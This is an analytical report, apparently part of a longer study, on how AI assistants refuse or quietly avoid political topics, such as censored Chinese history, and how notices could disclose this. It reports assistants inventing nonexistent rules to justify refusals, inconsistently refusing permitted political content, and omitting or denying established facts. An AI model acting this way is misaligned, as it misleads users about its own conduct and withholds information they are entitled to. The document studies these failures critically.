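Users outside China can usually look elsewhere if an assistant refuses, by turning to a search engine, an encyclopaedia or another assistant. Users in China have fewer alternatives, because other Chinese assistants follow the same rules and foreign ones may require a VPN. Still, the Beijing students mostly ignored a free tool for reading foreign news, so people won't necessarily use a better source even when they have one.

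Whether users know they are missing something depends on how the assistant avoids the topic. After an open refusal, the user knows that she has no answer, and she doesn't need to suspect censorship to look elsewhere. A student with an essay due tomorrow will search for the causes of the 1989 protests even if she thinks the assistant simply handles history questions poorly. The experiments on refusals found that people strongly disliked them, and this dislike may be useful if it drives people to another source.

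Few people notice what a hidden omission leaves out, and the omission probably also weakens their incentive to look for it. Hobbs and Roberts expect weaker gateway effects where people have a ready substitute for what they lost. A fluent paragraph about student protests that "came to an end in early June" can substitute for an account of the killings because it gives the user something to put in her essay.

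Instagram users bypassed the firewall out of habit, but habit probably keeps people using an assistant that avoids a few subjects. The block cut Instagram users off from the whole app, including the friends and celebrities they followed. An assistant that won't discuss Xi Jinping can still write emails and fix spreadsheets, so its users have much less reason to replace it. Those who do switch might find that the new assistant also answers other questions the old one avoided, much as the VPN users found Wikipedia. There is no evidence on how often this happens.

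There seem to be no published search or traffic data showing what people do after an assistant refuses. The "David Mayer" and DeepSeek incidents led many people to repeat the forbidden prompts, but these people were often testing the chatbot. Nobody appears to have counted how many went on to read about the subject.

Hobbs and Roberts used Wikipedia's page-view counts, and researchers could partly answer the question by comparing a topic's counts before and after news of an assistant's refusal. That would measure the effect of the publicity but miss most private refusals, which happen one at a time and would not produce a visible jump in traffic. Researchers could use an assistant's own logs to see whether users rephrase a refused question or give up, but not what they read elsewhere afterward.

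A better test would control which answer people receive and collect browsing records like Chen and Yang's. Researchers could ask people to find out about an unfamiliar historical event, randomly give them a full answer, an open refusal or a fluent answer that omits the central fact, and record which sites they visit next. Based on Roberts's conditions, people should search more after the refusal than after the incomplete answer. The size of that difference would show how far people make up for an open refusal by searching elsewhere.

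## Can an evasive answer make a settled fact look disputed or false?

A user who gets an evasive answer about a historical event and looks no further may conclude that historians disagree about it, or that it never happened. Experiments on news reporting provide fairly good evidence that presenting two sides can make a settled matter look disputed. There is less evidence that avoidance makes a true claim look false, and most of it is indirect. None of the experiments described here measured what people believed about an event after an assistant refused to discuss it.

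### One expert on each side

An assistant that presents the killings in Beijing in 1989 as one side of an argument is doing what some journalists have done with vaccines and climate change. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, tested how such reporting affects beliefs about vaccines and autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles that presented claims both for and against a link, only against it, only for it, or unrelated information. Those who read the balanced version were less certain than other participants that vaccines did not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

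Dixon and Clarke also found that readers' belief that experts were divided helped explain their lower certainty. They apparently reasoned that if the experts couldn't agree, the matter must be open. This is a sensible inference for someone who knows only what is in the article, so the experiment might just show that the article misinformed readers. It doesn't show that people reason badly about balance.

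In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ruled out that explanation by telling everyone exactly how many experts were on each side. In his second study, each participant read one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
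| Letting taxi fares rise at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of finding a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants saw only the percentages for their statement. Others also saw short comments from two economists, one who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax, for instance, the one who agreed wrote that this was "as clear as economics gets", while the other thought no sufficient tax was feasible worldwide.

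Koehler analysed answers from 393 people. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who had read the two comments saw much less agreement among the economists than people who had seen only the percentages did. They were also less likely to say the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements that did divide the economists.

The effect was clearest when Koehler asked how much the panel agreed, on a scale from very little to a lot. When he asked how many of 20 further economists would support the statement, the comments had no statistically clear effect. Participants may have remembered the percentages fairly well and still felt that the experts disagreed. Similarly, a user could remember that "most historians" accept an account but still think it is controversial.

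Koehler's first set of studies used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or felt neutral about each of ten unnamed films, then guessed each film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Those who read the extracts scored the acclaimed films between 1.6 and 4.9 points lower, on average, than those who saw only the counts. They also distinguished acclaimed films from mediocre ones less sharply, by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The largest difference came in the study where participants had to rate each extract, and so pay attention to it.

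Koehler offers several explanations for why the comments swayed people even when they had the exact numbers. People may not adjust enough for how a dissenting comment was selected, even though he told them. Enke's participants made a similar mistake when they ignored numbers they knew a source had left out. Seeing two opposed comments may also encourage people to imagine two camps of similar size, or the conflict may make everything seem less certain.

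These findings are about what people thought the experts believed. Koehler did not aim to test whether the comments changed participants' own opinions, and he chose films and economic questions on which few people were likely to have strong views. He also notes that earlier results were mixed. In Corbett and Durfee's 2004 experiment on science news, for example, adding comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed.

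A user might also distrust a balanced answer, since people often suspect that someone who claims to be neutral is hiding an opinion. She would then conclude that the assistant was being evasive, not that historians disagreed.

### Does it help to say where the evidence points?

Experiments on climate change had a more hopeful result than Koehler's. In three experiments, Imundo and Rapp (2021) showed people statements denying that climate change is a problem, either alone or paired with the mainstream scientific view. The denials made people think experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view appeared alongside them and whether or not the person making them was an expert. But among participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence, perceived agreement did not fall, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the scientific consensus.

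The university's own account, Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), says only that the effects were less strong after the reminder, not that they disappeared.

These results are compatible with Koehler's because the comparisons differ. All of Koehler's participants knew the economists' votes, so his experiment measured how far two opposed comments moved people from what they would have concluded from the votes alone. A reminder about climate scientists could raise perceived agreement above its starting level and still raise it less than it would have without the denials. The reminder also came last, in a sentence written to emphasise the consensus, whereas Koehler's participants saw a plain table of percentages.

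How the information is presented probably matters too. Koehler cites a 2015 experiment by Dixon, McKeever and colleagues in which figures on scientific agreement about vaccines did more to offset false balance when they came with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. An assistant usually answers in text, so users may easily miss a single clause about "most historians" beside a vivid account of the minority's case.

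The order of the comments had one effect in Koehler's economics study. Participants rated whether there was enough agreement to guide policy at an average of 3.25 out of 5 when the comment from the economist who agreed came first, and 2.87 when the dissenter's came first. Order did not affect the agreement ratings, so this difference may be an artifact of one question.

Political views can also change how much harm false balance does. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that giving climate contrarians and scientists an equal voice made people think scientists agreed less, and that this effect was stronger among people who supported free markets. If the same is true of history, a falsely balanced account of a government's crimes would create the most doubt among people who already sympathise with that government. That is only a guess,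 because supporting free markets and sympathising with a government are different attitudes.

### How chatbots handled debunked conspiracy theories

Chatbots sometimes create this kind of balance. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, including the claims that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. They wrote 5 to 15 questions for each theory, in the style of a casually curious person who had heard of it. They collected the replies from October to December 2024, so the models are now old.

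The chatbots usually described the conspiracy theory and answered it with facts. Perplexity, an AI search product, did this most consistently. Grok-2 Mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, more often presented the theory and the official account as though they deserved similar weight, especially in "Fun Mode", a setting that made it joke. When FitzGerald and colleagues asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Grok compared the truth to dark matter and wrote that there was "evidence of smoke".

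A reply's opening can also make a theory seem more credible, even if the facts further down are correct. ChatGPT 4 Mini began one answer about President Kennedy's assassination by mentioning theories of CIA involvement, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald, whom the official investigation held responsible. It later acknowledged that there was no concrete evidence against the CIA. FitzGerald and colleagues think that such an opening prepares some readers to doubt the official account. Koehler's policy question gives this idea a little support, but the audit did not include any users.

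Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided the problem by declining to answer 36 of the questions, mostly on political topics. Instead, it gave one of three very similar stock replies. One read, "I can't help with that right now," followed by a notice that Gemini could make mistakes and was still improving how it discussed elections and politics, and a suggestion to try Google Search.

This reply is more open than many refusals, because it mentions politics and directs the user elsewhere. But it also presents possible inaccuracy as the reason for not answering. Someone who asked whether Trump had staged the attempt on his life, and was told the chatbot might get the answer wrong, could reasonably think the facts were hard to establish. A plain "no, there is no evidence for that" would have been accurate and safe.

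The replies varied only slightly with the wording of the question. Chatbots countered the theory in 73 per cent of replies to neutral questions and 78 per cent of replies to questions that assumed it was true. They were non-committal in 18 and 14 per cent respectively. These non-committal figures are rough, because the researchers who classified the replies agreed only moderately about what counted as non-committal. Still, the figures suggest that a person with no suspicions could get a vague answer at least as often as a believer.

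### Replies that deny the premise

An assistant can also tell users outright that they are wrong. Meta AI called the attempt to assassinate Trump "a fictional event", and a Chinese model in Pan and Xu's audit claimed that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

The reply about Wei encourages the user to argue from silence and conclude that he probably isn't an activist, because official sources would mention it if he were, and they don't. McGrew's method is to judge such an argument by how likely the source was to record the fact. A government that imprisons a man for his politics has reason not to describe him as a campaigner for democracy, so the sentence could be literally true and still give the user almost no reason to change her mind.

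To interpret the reply correctly, a user has to know whose silence it reflects. Someone familiar with Chinese politics will notice the word "official" and discount the reply. Someone who has just come across Wei's name may take it to mean that no record exists, and conclude that her source was mistaken.

Denying the premise gives that second user only one account, whereas false balance would give her two to choose between. The denial also answers her question, so she has less reason to think the assistant avoided anything. Whether she believes it depends largely on how much she trusts the assistant and what else she knows. Most Americans who saw the "fictional event" reply would have known it was wrong, because the shooting had been widely reported.

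### When a missing label looks like approval

Research on fact-checking gives the clearest evidence that people draw conclusions from missing information. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied the warnings that Facebook had begun to attach to false news stories. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so many false stories carry no warning. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that readers would take a missing warning to mean that a story had passed a fact-check.

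They first showed 24 headlines, half true and half false, to 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw six of the twelve false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants rated the accuracy of every headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the other group, false headlines averaged 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. True headlines were also rated slightly higher in the group that saw warnings, at 0.542 compared with 0.530.

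The increase for unmarked headlines was tiny, though about a third as large as the fall for marked ones. The researchers asked some of the people who had seen warnings what they thought about the unmarked headlines, and 21.5 per cent thought someone had checked and verified them.

The second experiment used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all social media users willing to share political content there, each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, they chose 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When 12 of the false headlines were stamped, they chose 16.1 per cent of those but 36.2 per cent of the four unstamped ones.

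This was a reasonable inference. The researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the headlines, and that an unmarked headline was either true or unchecked. Of the 20 unmarked headlines, 16 were true, so a missing stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50 to 80 per cent. That gave people a good reason to share unmarked headlines more readily, including the four that were false.

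A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the true headlines. That left eight unmarked headlines, four true and four false, so a missing stamp meant only that nobody had checked. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than the group that saw no stamps. In Pennycook and colleagues' Bayesian model, the effect also falls to zero once true stories carry a label.

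If an assistant has corrected several mistaken premises in a conversation and then lets one pass, the user may take its silence as agreement. An omission could also make a true claim seem false. Suppose an assistant lists the well-known massacres of the twentieth century and leaves out one that the user has heard about from a friend. The user might decide that the friend had repeated a rumour, because the assistant seemed to be listing the real ones.

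The experiments don't test this second case, and they provide even less evidence about refusals. Participants always read the claim itself, and only a verdict on it was missing. A user who gets a refusal usually has no claim to assess, and she can see that the assistant has declined to answer. The missing warning also made false claims seem truer, whereas the worry about avoidance is that a missing fact makes a true claim seem false.

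Participants in the second experiment also knew the rule for attaching a label. Few users know when their assistant will object to a premise or leave out an event, so they may draw weaker conclusions from its silence, or none. The nearest comparison with an assistant is consistent with this. Nahar and colleagues found no difference in how accurate a system's other answers seemed when it occasionally refused to answer.

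### What people take from an assistant's ordinary answers

Experiments show that people learn from assistants' ordinary answers, so evasive answers may also affect what they believe. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people remembered more from a ChatGPT summary of a historical event than from one written by humans. The study used two events that few Americans know well. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create departments of ethnic studies.

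In the first of two studies, 193 people read about the strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read about both events in either ChatGPT summaries or shortened Wikipedia articles. In both studies, those who read ChatGPT's version answered more factual questions correctly, by about half a standard deviation. Knowing that an AI system had written the text made no clear difference.

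To make the comparison fair, the researchers made sure that every text contained the answers to the questions. The studies therefore only show what happens when an assistant includes the important facts. People who remember its summaries well will presumably also remember an incomplete one well, and they may feel better informed than they are.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also measured readers' political opinions, apparently in the same large experiment. Besides the ordinary ChatGPT summary, the experiment used versions with a liberal or a conservative slant, all of them factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

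| Text | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Conservative ChatGPT summary | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT summary | 3.57 |
| Liberal ChatGPT summary | 3.67 |

The difference between Wikipedia and the ordinary summary is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and somewhat fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summary had no significant effect in any group. The deliberately liberal summary had a clearer effect in all three groups.

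People who read the slanted summaries learned the facts at least as well as those who read the ordinary one, so a reader could do well in a quiz on the strike and still have absorbed a point of view. This is relevant to avoidance because choosing what to emphasise is a milder version of choosing what to leave out. But opinions about strikes are different from beliefs about whether an event took place, and a shift of a tenth of a point is much smaller than the change needed to persuade somebody that a massacre never happened.

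In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell says the study would probably have found nothing if it had used familiar events such as the September 11 attacks, because many people already have firm opinions about them. By the same reasoning, a misleading answer may have little effect on a reader who asks about Tiananmen Square and has seen the photographs, but it should have more effect on one asking about an unfamiliar provincial protest.

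*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in Britain just after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users had used them for political information before the vote, which amounts to as many as 13 per cent of all eligible voters.

In a separate experiment, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. They rated how much they agreed with a set of true and false statements before and after the research. Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the change was nearly the same size with both methods.

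These people accepted accurate corrections from a chatbot, so they might also accept a wrong one, such as the claim about Wei Jingsheng. A follow-up with 1,711 people gives some reason to doubt this. Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed, and neither version changed people's beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But a model can argue for a side and still state the facts accurately, and the researchers did not instruct it to hide anything. They also note that they did not test models known for strong political bias.

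### Treating a real dispute as settled

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake by presenting one side of a real dispute as fact. R1's claim that Taiwan has always belonged to China is an example. A user who knew nothing about the subject would learn the Chinese government's position without learning that anybody disputes it.

In a less political example, the economists in Koehler's study split almost evenly on the minimum wage, with 38 per cent agreeing that a rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs and 36 per cent disagreeing. An assistant that confidently gave either answer would mislead users about what economists think. Reading comments from both sides did little to distort participants' impressions of this question, so balance does little harm when experts are divided.

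False claims of agreement may persuade people for the same reason that true ones do. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, an accurate statement that scientists agreed strengthened people's belief in climate change. Readers who can't judge the evidence themselves would have trouble telling that statement from an equally confident false one.

The Kennedy assassination shows how hard it can be to tell a settled question from an open one. FitzGerald and colleagues listed the theory that someone other than Oswald killed Kennedy as "comprehensively debunked", and they criticised chatbots for entertaining it. They also thought the chatbots' unusually open-minded replies probably reflected the "considerable number of genuinely open questions" that remain. Both statements can be right, because some questions about the assassination may be unanswered even if there is no good evidence of a second killer.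 A chatbot has to distinguish those questions from the debunked theory, and it would also be wrong to call everything about the case settled.

FitzGerald and colleagues recommend that chatbots learn to recognise conspiratorial styles of questioning, whatever the topic, and respond with a firm rebuttal. This would handle new theories better than a list of forbidden theories would, but the chatbot would also rebut questions about conspiracies that turned out to be real. FitzGerald and colleagues mention that theories about Kennedy's death spread at a time of real government scandals and cover-ups, which such a chatbot might also have dismissed.

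Often only part of a subject is settled. The killings of 1989 are established, for example, but the number of dead is not. An assistant that hedges about the whole event because the number is uncertain makes the killings look disputed. Giving a single death toll as fact is also misleading, because it hides that uncertainty.

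## What can an assistant say when it will not answer?

Companies have some good reasons to keep an assistant from answering political questions, but hardly any of them require it to hide what it is doing. Telling users what is missing and why is difficult, however, because models often give false reasons, and an honest notice could make users doubt correct answers.

### When holding back makes sense

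Early reports about an attack or an unfinished vote count are often wrong, and a model's training data may include nothing about the event. Meta gave a similar reason for blocking questions about the shooting in Butler, but it was slow to update the assistant's reply, so such a block needs an end date. Users would have had less reason to suspect a plot if the assistant had said that Meta was waiting for reliable reports.

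Companies may also want to avoid influencing how people vote, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* suggests this worry is realistic. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the view with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' position without inventing evidence. In the group that saw no warning about bias, average agreement with the original view fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after only three exchanges, and 34.4 per cent of the group gave up the view completely.

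An assistant that could change votes this easily would have a great deal of power, so it makes sense for a company to stop it from recommending candidates. But that doesn't justify withholding facts, such as who won the last election or how a candidate voted on a bill. Voters need those facts, and withholding them can influence a vote too.

Legal risk is harder to assess. El Touny notes that American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a language model writes its own replies, and courts have debated whether the law protects those too. A company that fears a lawsuit, especially a small one, may find it cheaper to refuse. This motive is plausible, though El Touny has no evidence that it caused any particular refusal.

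The law may also come to penalise hidden avoidance. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026. It concerns companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Calvert considers this concern speculative because all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. But if the Commission adopts the statement, a company whose assistant quietly leaves out facts for political reasons would presumably face more legal risk than one whose assistant openly declines to answer.

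### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec is its published set of rules for how models should behave. OpenAI released the latest version on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

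An assistant can follow that principle and still decline to give an opinion, but giving a false excuse is much harder to reconcile with it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a model should abandon only when explicitly instructed to. An earlier version of the Model Spec also told models not to steer users by leaving out key perspectives, according to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

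OpenAI also says it will never use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Its *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for instance because of local laws. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the company's "red line" principles unchanged, so these promises presumably still hold.

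OpenAI does not promise that the disclosure will appear in the conversation, so a user might have to find it on a website. Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give the models their own instructions. OpenAI encourages but does not require these companies to follow its transparency principles.

The Model Spec also describes only the model, not filters or other parts of a product. A separate tool stopped ChatGPT from writing "David Mayer". OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and it usually writes the rules up to three months ahead of the models' behavior. A published rule still lets someone who gets a strange refusal check whether the company intended it.

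Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's main document, the Claude constitution, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. The company's stated aim of political even-handedness mostly concerns opinions. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude models often declined to give an opinion and instead offered related facts or several points of view. When the Board asked whether to support the Japanese government, Grok 4 Fast answered "No", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that no simple yes or no was appropriate and that the answer depended on the user's own values and view of specific policies.

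Grok's bluntness fits the policy of its maker, xAI, which says it wants to "maximize" users' control. Gemini 3 Flash was about as reluctant as Claude to give opinions, but Google had not announced an aim comparable to Anthropic's when the Board published its report in July 2026. Gemini users therefore had less information for judging whether a refusal was deliberate.

Claude's answer about Japan seems fine because Claude declined to give a verdict, explained why and withheld no facts. The same answer would be evasive if the user had asked who won the last Japanese election. A general commitment to even-handedness alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, and Claude treated different countries' leaders very differently despite having one.

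### Reasons that models made up

The Oversight Board asked models to write protest flyers, requesting each flyer five times. It found that when models refused, they sometimes cited rules that apparently did not exist. The table gives three examples.

| Model | Flyer it refused | Reason in one of the refusals | Leaders it criticised in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, 4 of 5 times | It can't make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country" | Donald Trump and Charles III |
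| Gemini 3 Pro | Xi Jinping of China, 3 of 5 times | It does not produce content that criticises "specific world leaders" | Trump, Charles III, Erdoğan and the leaders of Chile, Japan and Taiwan |
| Llama 4 Maverick | King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia, 5 of 5 times | Criticising specific individuals "can be risky and potentially harmful" | The same six as Gemini 3 Pro |

Eight of the ten models at times claimed that they could not create material targeting political leaders, and at other times created it. Claude wrote ten flyers against Trump and Charles III, so it could not really have had a rule about every political figure.

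A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text, and may have no connection with what caused the refusal. The Board warns that these explanations are unreliable even though they sound confident. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the study, calls them potentially "highly misleading" in the comment *An Export We Don't Want*. The problem isn't limited to flyers, since GPT-4.1 also gave a false excuse about the length of a Wikipedia article.

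A false reason for refusing can mislead a user more than no reason at all. Someone who reads only "I can't help with that" is left wondering why, and she may try the same request with another leader's name. That comparison would show her that the answer depends on the country. If the assistant falsely says that it never criticises any political figure, it looks neutral and she has little reason to try another name.

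The Board did not test whether users believe such explanations. Users probably often do, since the invented reasons made people in the refusal experiments more satisfied, at least when refusals were rare.

### What a useful notice would contain

The Oversight Board wants companies to give users a "clear and specific notice" when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. The Board counts informal requests as government pressure, as well as formal ones, and wants companies to publish how they respond to them.

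At a minimum, a notice should make clear whether the assistant is unable to answer or has instructions not to. El Touny separates these two kinds of refusal, using a classification simplified from earlier research. A model cannot answer if the question is about an event after its training ended or if nobody knows the answer. In its developer's view, it should not answer if the reply would break a law or expose somebody's private life.

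El Touny also suggests that when Copilot refused to summarise documents about the war in Gaza, it could have explained that the topic is sensitive because it involves graphic violence and a continuing conflict. This is better than "blocked content", but it doesn't answer her question about who decided to block it. She also proposes showing a warning about graphic material, or asking the user's age, and then providing the summary. If violence was the real concern, either step would have addressed it without withholding the summary from adults.

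When a refusal names a specific law, the user can check whether that law applies to her. When the Board, working from Australia, asked for a flyer about the king of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. An Australian user could see that Thai law does not apply to her and object to the refusal. Llama 4 Maverick's remark that such content needs "careful consideration" of legal and cultural implications is too vague for her to dispute.

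But a company can write an accurate notice only if it knows why the assistant didn't answer. If a filter or a written instruction blocked the answer, the company knows the rule and can attach a message to it, rather than relying on the model's own explanation. If the model learned to avoid the topic in training, the company may not know what caused it. The Board could not determine the causes of the differences it found, and it suspects that some of them come from weak associations in the training data.

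In those cases, a company can honestly say only that its model tends to refuse requests about certain countries. It would have to test for this, as the Board did, and publish the results. The Board recommends both and also wants companies to share the information with businesses that build products on their models.

Some governments may not allow a truthful notice. A Chinese company, for example, might reasonably fear that a message about censorship would count as harming the nation's image. Courts can also forbid a notice, as in the Trafigura case. Users of a service that can't give one would depend on outsiders to tell them what it avoids.

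### Lessons from removed posts and search results

Social media companies and search engines have faced this problem for two decades. Google, for example, sometimes tells users on its search pages that it has removed results because of a legal request. Google, Meta and X also publish information about the requests they receive from governments.

The best-documented precedent is Meta's notices to people whose posts it removes. After a case about posts on the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell people why it had removed their posts and whether a government had asked it to. Meta made the change in 2024 and published evidence that users received these notices. This shows that a very large company can send specific notices, but it does not show whether people understood them, believed them or looked for the missing material.

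The comparison with assistants is also imperfect. A person who learns that Meta has removed her post already knows what the post said. Someone who reads that a search engine has removed a result knows less but can still see the other results. After an assistant refuses, a user may have only the notice, so it needs to describe what is missing.

Social media companies have also learned to block a post only in the country where the law applies. The refusals the Board received in Australia show that several assistants don't limit their refusals this way. A company whose assistant did would need fewer notices, because most users would get an answer.

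### Other sources, and facts without a verdict

A notice can also tell the user where else to look. This could matter a lot, because students in Beijing who received free access to foreign news mostly ignored it until somebody encouraged them to read it. But the suggested source must not be under the same restriction. Kimi refused to help a user with a petition in a Chinese city and sent her to official channels, meaning the government she wanted to petition.

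El Touny asks what happens to people whose country or employer gives them access only to Copilot. Suggesting another assistant would not help them, but naming a report or book might, since they could look for it in a library.

Often the assistant doesn't need to refuse, because it can give the facts and decline only to speculate or judge. After a shooting, it can report what officials have confirmed without guessing at the gunman's motive. If a user asks about a president, it can list what he has done in office and let the user decide whether he has done a good job. This addresses most of the concerns about breaking news and influencing votes, and it withholds much less than a refusal would.

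The method fails if the assistant treats a fact as an opinion, as America.gov's chatbot did when it described election results as political commentary. It can also create false balance if the question is settled.

### Could an honest notice damage trust in true answers?

A company might object that announcing its assistant's restrictions would make people distrust everything else it says. The experiment with ChatGPT and economic misconceptions is the best evidence on this, because it measured what people believed after a warning. Its 2,144 participants were in four groups that differed only in what they saw before the conversation.

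| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| A blank waiting screen | 1.20 | |
| A general warning that AI systems may be biased | Almost the same as with no warning | No detectable loss |
| A warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other political party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with details of the chief executive's political ties and a photograph | 0.86 | 28% |

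The photograph showed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the party the participant opposed, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Of the people who saw this warning, the strongest one, 22.1 per cent gave up their mistaken view completely, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who saw no warning. The true reduction in persuasiveness could plausibly be from 16 to 40 per cent.

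In their conversations, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The warning reduced persuasion by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, and people who said they knew a lot about the topic were not clearly more or less affected than others.

In this experiment, ChatGPT argued for the view that most economists hold, so the warning left people more attached to a mistaken belief. Every statement about Altman was true and the photographs were real, but his donations have no bearing on whether tax cuts pay for themselves. A true statement about a company's politics can evidently make people resist accurate information, particularly when it tells them little about whether the answer is right.

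Unlike these warnings, a notice about a refusal concerns a question that the assistant did not answer, and it need not suggest that the assistant is hostile to the user's party. If it names a Chinese regulation, it also gives the user a good reason to be careful with the same assistant's account of Chinese politics. She would be worse off only if her distrust spread to subjects that the regulation doesn't affect, such as chemistry or tax. The experiment can't show whether people would limit their distrust in this way, although the strongest warning did slightly reduce trust in AI chatbots in general.

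The general warning had no detectable effect, which suggests that the standard reminder that AI can make mistakes neither protects users nor does the company much harm. A specific notice would probably do more of both. The best way to limit the damage may be to state exactly which subject the restriction covers, so that users know to be suspicious only there. Researchers could test this by adding different notices to the same set of accurate answers and measuring which answers people still believed.

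### One question, two replies

Suppose a user asks, "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" and a company's rules forbid its assistant from discussing his politics. Both of these replies are invented.

| Kind of avoidance | Reply |
|---|---|
| Silent | "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and literary critic. He was born in Changchun in 1955, taught at Beijing Normal University and died of liver cancer in 2017." |
| Declared | "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and literary critic. He was born in Changchun in 1955, taught at Beijing Normal University and died of liver cancer in 2017. This answer leaves out his political activity and its consequences. The company that runs this service blocks that subject to comply with Chinese rules on generative AI. The Nobel Prize website has a fuller account." |

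Everything in the first reply is true, but a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to think he was a dissident or went to prison. The second reply adds very little about his life, but she learns from it what kind of information is missing, who blocked it and where to find it. She can also test the stated reason for the omission by asking about a dissident from another country.

A company that could not safely mention the Chinese rules could still include the sentence about what the answer leaves out. That sentence alone would give her a reason to look him up.
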